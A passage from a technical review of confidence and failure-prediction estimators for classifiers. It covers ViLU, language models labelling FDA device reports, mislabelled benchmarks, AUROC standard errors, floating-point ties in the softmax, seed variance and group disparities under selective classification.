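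Refitting ViLU to other vision-language models worked well. Lafon and colleagues tried two larger versions of CLIP and two versions of SigLIP, a similar model with a different training objective. These are the AUROCs on ImageNet:

| Model | MSP | ViLU |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.0% | 90.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82.9% | 91.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 86.8% | 91.3% |

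ViLU's gain is smaller for the models with a better MSP, but it never disappears. All four models use vision transformers, so the test doesn't show whether the gain extends to convolutional models.

ViLU also has an advantage over the MSP because it learns from labelled examples of the task. It needed about 2.5% of the ImageNet training data, or roughly 32,000 images, to beat the MSP. Someone with that many labels could train a better classifier instead, a doubt that NeighborAgg also raised on tabular data.

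Lafon and colleagues therefore also trained ViLU on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images from the web, and applied it unchanged to 12 of the datasets. This tests ViLU on new tasks but with the same classifier. Their results show ViLU ahead of the MSP on eight datasets and behind on four, although they write that it consistently beat the MSP on all 12. On average, its false-positive rate at 95% true positives was 68.6%, against 70.5% for the MSP. When ViLU was trained on each dataset, its average over all 13 was about 30%. Nearly all of ViLU's benefit therefore depends on labels from the target task.

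### Language models as classifiers

Language models can classify text in several ways, and the choice affects which confidence scores are available. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models on reports of medical device problems from the US Food and Drug Administration, whose staff label the fault in the device and the harm to the patient. There are 1,154 possible labels, and a report has almost nine on average. The researchers trained some of the models on reports up to 2023 and tested all of them on 10,288 reports from July 2024 to June 2025.

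They used the models in four ways:

- They added a classification layer to a model and trained it to output a probability for each label.
- They trained a model to write out the labels as text.
- They gave an ordinary chat model ten similar reports with their labels and asked it to label a new one.
- They did the same with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

For the classification layers, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the label probabilities. For models that write text, Agarwal and colleagues combined the word probabilities with the variation among repeated answers. They also asked models to state their confidence.

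Predictions for a report with nine labels can be partly right, so they can't simply be marked as correct or failed. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure the overlap between predicted and true labels, which is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. They calculate the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) from this overlap, so here PRR is not just a rescaled AUROC.

The best classifiers did not have the best uncertainty scores. Llama-3.1-8B with a classification layer had the highest macro F1 (F1 averaged equally over all labels), at 0.54, and models of this type had competitive uncertainty scores. Models trained to write the labels had the most reliable uncertainty scores but classified less well than models of similar size with a classification layer. Reasoning models were good at rare labels, and GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had the highest F1 on the rarest group,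 at 0.34. But reasoning models had surprisingly weak uncertainty scores, and the confidence that models stated in words did not reliably predict their errors.

These results suggest that a score that works for one kind of language model may not work for another. They don't show that reasoning itself harms error detection, because both the models and the scores differed. Entropy over all 1,154 labels can be calculated only for models with a classification layer. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's word probabilities, so users who switch to it can't calculate the combined score.

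Label quality adds further doubt, since Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has formally checked how consistently the agency's staff assign the labels.

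## What can distort a comparison between estimators

A benchmark can't mark failures correctly if its class labels are wrong. Suppose a photograph of a wolf has the label "husky" and the classifier answers "wolf". The benchmark records a failure, so an estimator scores worse if it assigns high confidence to this correct answer than if it assigns low confidence.

### Wrong labels

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how common wrong labels are among the images that classifiers miss. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images suit this test because people have relabelled all of them twice. In the main relabelling, annotators drew a box around each noticeable object, and Guo counted an original label as wrong if no box matched it. The study used 103 public classifiers, and its main results come from 66 convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet's labels:

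| Images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All ImageNet validation images | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 misclassifies | 28% |
| Those that all 66 networks misclassify | 61% |
| ImageNet-V2 (a newer test set), those that one ResNet-50 misclassifies | 27% |
| ImageNet-V2, those that all 66 networks misclassify | 67% |

All 66 networks misclassified the same 1,892 ImageNet images. Only 11% of these images show a single, correctly labelled object. The exact shares depend on the annotators, since the two relabellings differ on 14% of the images, but the second relabelling gives an even higher figure for the shared failures (69%). The other 37 classifiers, including zero-shot models and models pretrained on far more data, showed nearly the same pattern.

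Wrong labels can also hide failures. The ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the images, so its mislabelled failures make up about 7% of the whole set. That leaves about 4% of the set where its prediction matched a wrong label and counted as correct.

The effect on AUROC is easy to estimate in a simple case. If a share q of the recorded failures are really correct predictions, and the estimator scores them like any other correct prediction, then

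measured AUROC = (1 − q) × true AUROC + q × ½

With q = 0.28, a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.79, a perfect ranking would get only 0.86, and the differences between estimators would shrink by 28%. But 28% is only a rough guide to q. A classifier can also be truly wrong about a mislabelled image, which makes q smaller. About 30% of the images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, and a classifier that predicts one of the others is unfairly marked wrong, which makes q larger.

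Wrong test labels distort a comparison more as classifiers improve, because better classifiers make fewer real errors. In CIFAR-10, about 80 of the 10,000 test labels differ from the most common of about 50 human votes. Among the failures of networks with 92% to 94.5% accuracy, 5% to 6.5% had a wrong label. The best classifier that Guo tested on CIFAR-10 failed on only about 80 images. If it failed on 47% of the mislabelled images, as the typical classifier did, nearly half of its failures had a wrong label. The effect also depends on the metric. AURC gives the most weight to confident errors, which Traub and colleagues found to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

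Automatic cleaning is not a good substitute for checking labels by hand. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed all 40,000 test pages of a collection of scanned documents and found that 11.8% had a wrong or doubtful label. Confident learning, a method that flags examples whose label conflicts with a model's predictions, estimated the share at only 2% to 6%. With its default settings, it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Using it to clean a failure-prediction benchmark would also be circular, because it tends to flag confident failures whether or not their labels are wrong. Deleting those examples would make the confidence score being tested look better than it is.

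Guo measured accuracy rather than failure prediction, so nobody can tell from this study how often corrected labels would change the ranking of estimators.

### Few failures

Even with perfect labels, an AUROC based on few failures is imprecise. Hanley and McNeil published a formula for its standard error in 1982, which *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods* applies to gene-expression data. For an AUROC of A, with n_f failures and n_c correct predictions, it is

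SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_f − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_c − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_f × n_c)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that a random correct prediction ranks above two random failures, and Q₂ the chance that two random correct predictions both rank above the same failure.

Take an AUROC of 0.90 with 100 failures and 9,900 correct predictions. Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and A² is 0.81, so

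SE² = (0.09 + 99 × 0.0082 + 9,899 × 0.0426) / 990,000 = 0.00043

The standard error is 0.021, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. Nearly all of the sum comes from the last term, which is divided by n_c again at the end, so only the number of failures matters much. Ten times as many correct predictions would leave the standard error at 0.021. For the same AUROC, other test sets give:

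| Failures | Correct predictions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 116 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 0.009 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 0.004 |

The first row is about the size of the test set of breast scans used by Bernhardt and colleagues.

Swapping failures and correct predictions in the formula changes the result from 0.021 to 0.009, because the formula assumes that one group's scores are much more spread out than the other's. Failures fit the role of the more spread-out group better, since an accurate classifier usually gives most of its correct predictions nearly the same high confidence. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the individual scores, on forty sets of results from drug-design software. The two agreed closely, except where there were only 8 or 16 positives.

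A standard error of 0.021 seems to rule out any conclusion about two estimators that differ by 0.02. But estimators tested on the same predictions share most of their luck. If the test set happens to contain many failures that look like easy correct predictions, both AUROCs fall together and the difference between them changes much less. With a correlation r between the two AUROCs,

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

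If both standard errors are 0.021, the difference has a standard error of 0.029 when the two estimates are uncorrelated (r = 0), but only 0.009 when r = 0.9. A gap of 0.02 is then 0.7 and 2.2 standard errors, respectively. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study comparing two medical tests with continuous results needed 68% fewer participants when the correlation between the tests was 0.8 instead of 0.3.

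A paired test can estimate the correlation between two estimators' AUROCs from the data. The software package *pROC* resamples the test cases 2,000 times, calculates both AUROCs on each resample, and uses the spread of their differences. DeLong's method uses a formula instead of resampling. Its usual form requires a frozen classifier, so that both estimators are evaluated on the same failures. If an estimator changes the classifier's predictions, researchers can still resample the test cases, but they have to recalculate each method's failures along with its AUROC.

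### Rounding errors

A computer can turn a good ranking into thousands of ties. Jaeger and colleagues noticed this when they tried to save disk space by storing logits as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and the MSP suddenly ranked failures much worse. They then found that 32 bits were often not enough either. These are AUROCs of the MSP on ordinary test images:

| Classifier and dataset | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
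|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 72.7% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 79.3% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |

The MSP equals 1 / (1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(z_j − z_max) over every class except the top one. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so if S is below about 0.00000006, 1 + S rounds to 1 and the MSP is then exactly 1. If only one other class contributes noticeably to S, this happens once the top logit exceeds that class's logit by about 17. The corresponding difference is about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit.

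Suppose a failure has a lead of 18 and a correct prediction has a lead of 30. Their MSPs differ from 1 by about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³, so the correct prediction should rank higher. At 32 bits both round to exactly 1, and the AUROC counts the pair as a tie, worth half a correct ranking. Rounding affects very confident classifiers most. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, it affected 82% of the predictions at 32 bits and 2% at 64 bits.

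The numerical precision of the softmax can reverse a comparison between estimators. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's AURC × 1,000 was 3.48 with the 32-bit MSP, 0.95 with the 64-bit MSP, and 1.48 with the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use the softmax. At the standard 32-bit precision, the Mahalanobis distance would have seemed far better than the MSP, although the 64-bit MSP is better.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature to shrink the gaps between them. With more than two classes, a temperature can also reorder the predictions, so converting to 64 bits is preferable. Ranking by −ln S also avoids the problem, because it gives the same order as the exact MSP without rounding near 1. Rabanser and Papernot suggest adding tiny random numbers to break ties, but this can't recover the order lost to rounding.

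### Tuning, base classifiers and seeds

A new estimator can outperform the baselines because its developers put more effort into tuning it. In Cattelan and Silva's tests on EfficientNet-V2-XL, temperature scaling did much better when they chose the temperature to optimize AURC instead of calibration. Another estimator could therefore beat temperature scaling tuned for calibration but lose to it when it is tuned for AURC.

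*Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann et al., 2026), a study of anomaly detection (the search for unusual records in a dataset), suggests that such distortions are common. It compares how much the datasets, the metric, the random seed and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) affect the ranking of algorithms. The choice of hyperparameters and the number of datasets mattered much more than the metric or the seed.

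A weak base classifier can also make a new estimator look better than it is, because the classifier makes mistakes that are easy to detect. The trust score's lead over a neural network's own confidence shrank as the network trained longer, so stopping training early would have exaggerated the trust score's advantage.

The original ConfidNet paper reported a higher AUROC for ConfidNet than for the dropout-averaged MSP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result, but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate and that dropout averaging had the better AURC on both datasets.

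Random seeds are a separate source of error. The seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so two runs with different seeds produce different classifiers. Paired tests don't account for this variation. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that DeLong's method treats both trained models as fixed and accounts only for the choice of test cases. Resampling the test set of a single trained network has the same limitation.

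*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) documents a comparison that would have come out wrong with a single seed. On HacRED, a dataset for extracting relationships from text, the standard deviation between seeds was 5.1 times the margin of error from resampling the test set. When the analysis included the variation across five seeds, the interval for the effect no longer excluded zero. In another group of the study's comparisons, the standard deviation between seeds was smaller than the resampling margin.

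A few runs give only a rough idea of this variation. The 95% margin of error of an average is about 2.5 standard deviations with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Three runs, the number Hofman and colleagues used, can therefore reveal large differences but not small ones.

### Averages that hide groups

An estimator can lower the average error rate while raising it for some of the people or objects in the data. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on five datasets where classifiers tend to rely on a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, for example, most training photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so networks learn to use the background. The paper grouped examples by label and clue, such as waterbirds on land, and withheld the predictions with the lowest MSP.

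Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. The group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage fared very differently:

- On CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair color in photographs of celebrities, its accuracy fell.
- On Waterbirds, a set of chest X-rays and a set of online comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% at half coverage, while the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

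Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network trained on chest X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

To see how confidence can mislead within a group, give each prediction its confidence with a plus sign if it is correct and a minus sign if it is wrong. Suppose these values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for 90% of the inputs and on −0.5 for the other 10%. The system accepts a prediction if its confidence is at least 1:

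| | Large group | Small group | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | 84% | 31% | 79% |
| Accuracy on accepted inputs | 96% | 18% | 90% |

The threshold removes all predictions between −1 and 1. In the small group, most of the remaining predictions are below −1, so the accepted predictions are less accurate than the withheld ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, raising the threshold increases accuracy if it was at least 50% at full coverage and decreases it if it was lower.

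"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" also compares each classifier with a group-agnostic reference, which accepts the same numbers of correct predictions and failures but picks them at random, regardless of group. The worst groups did substantially worse than under this reference. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results. The remedy that worked was training the classifier with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group. This made accuracy more even across groups at full coverage, and withholding predictions then helped every group. However, group DRO requires a group label for each training example.

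*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) later replicated the finding only in part. It tested three vision-language models, two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, without training them further. Its confidence score was the margin between the two largest logits, which ranks predictions like the MSP when there are two classes. On Waterbirds, this score left the worst group with a higher error rate than the group-agnostic reference in five of six cases. With OpenAI's CLIP, for example, the rates were 28.1% and 22.7%. On NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of object in six settings, the worst group's error rate was not clearly higher than the reference for any of the three models.

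The study also measured the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-covered group. Aiming for 80% coverage, the researchers compared the margin with the largest logit:

| | Waterbirds | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap with the margin | 13.3 to 22.0 points | 6.1 to 9.6 points |
| Change in the gap with the largest logit | −9.1 to −17.9 | +0.3 to −4.3 |
| Change in overall error rate | +1.5 to +2.3 | +3.9 to +4.3 |
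| Change in the worst group's error rate | −2.0 to +1.8 (no clear change) | +5.4 to +6.6 |

Using the largest logit distributed rejections much more evenly on Waterbirds but led to more errors. On NICO++, it increased errors more and improved evenness less. Random noise can also even out coverage, so Sahoo and colleagues used the margin with added noise as a baseline. For OpenAI's CLIP on NICO++, the largest logit was no better than that baseline.

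The margin had the better AUGRC in every combination of model, dataset and prompts. Readers of a benchmark that reported only this average would favor the margin everywhere and would not see how unevenly it withholds predictions on Waterbirds.

### Which part of the gap belongs to the estimator

Rabanser and Papernot offer a way to sort these influences. At each coverage c, they compare a classifier's accuracy on accepted inputs with the accuracy that a perfect ordering would give. Averaged over all coverages, this gap is the excess AURC. They bound it by five terms:

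gap(c) ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling noise + shift and imperfect training

Their experiments change one influence at a time and observe the gap. Several use "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents of points:

| Term | What it describes | What they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Errors that even the best possible classifier would make | Noise in two moons; CIFAR images on which human labellers disagreed |
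| Model limits | How far the classifier falls short of the best possible one | Logistic regression or a small neural network on two moons; three sizes of convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and photographs of cars |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | MSP, temperature scaling, ensembles and a training method that learns to abstain |
| Sampling noise | Chance variation in a finite test set | Described by a formula, C × √(ln(1/δ) / n) |
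| Shift and imperfect training | Changed data, or training that stops short of the best solution | Distorted two moons; corrupted CIFAR-10; the new hospital in Camelyon17 |

In the sampling term, n is the number of test examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and C is an unspecified constant. More label noise, weaker models and stronger shifts widened the gap. Ensembles narrowed it more than any other confidence method.

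These experiments don't produce five numbers that add up to the gap. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, since a larger network often improves both the classifier and its ranking. The bound's printed formula for model limits is also zero whenever a two-class classifier predicts class 1, even if that prediction is wrong. A natural correction uses the best classifier's chance of being right minus this classifier's chance. But label noise and model limits then add up to the selective risk, which is already at least as large as the gap. Adding ranking error only loosens the bound, so the terms aren't shares of the gap.

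Their proof contains a more useful result, an exact split into two parts:

gap(c) = (perfect ordering − best achievable ordering) + ranking error

The best achievable ordering ranks inputs by their true probability of being classified correctly. If a classifier has a 90% chance of being right on every input, a perfect ordering would have no errors up to 90% coverage, but no estimator could get below a 10% error rate. The first part then accounts for the whole gap, and the ranking error is zero.

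The first part depends only on the classifier and the data. Two estimators that rank the predictions of the same frozen classifier share the same label noise and model limits, so any difference between their gaps is a difference in ranking error, apart from sampling noise. This also holds on shifted data, where a better ranking still narrows the gap and the classifier's extra mistakes don't count against either estimator.

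An estimator that retrains or averages the classifier can change both parts, as well as the accuracy. Fewer errors benefit the user, but they reflect a better classifier and aren't evidence of better failure prediction. On real data, nobody knows the true probability that the prediction for each input is correct, so researchers can tell which of two estimators has the smaller ranking error but not how much error remains.
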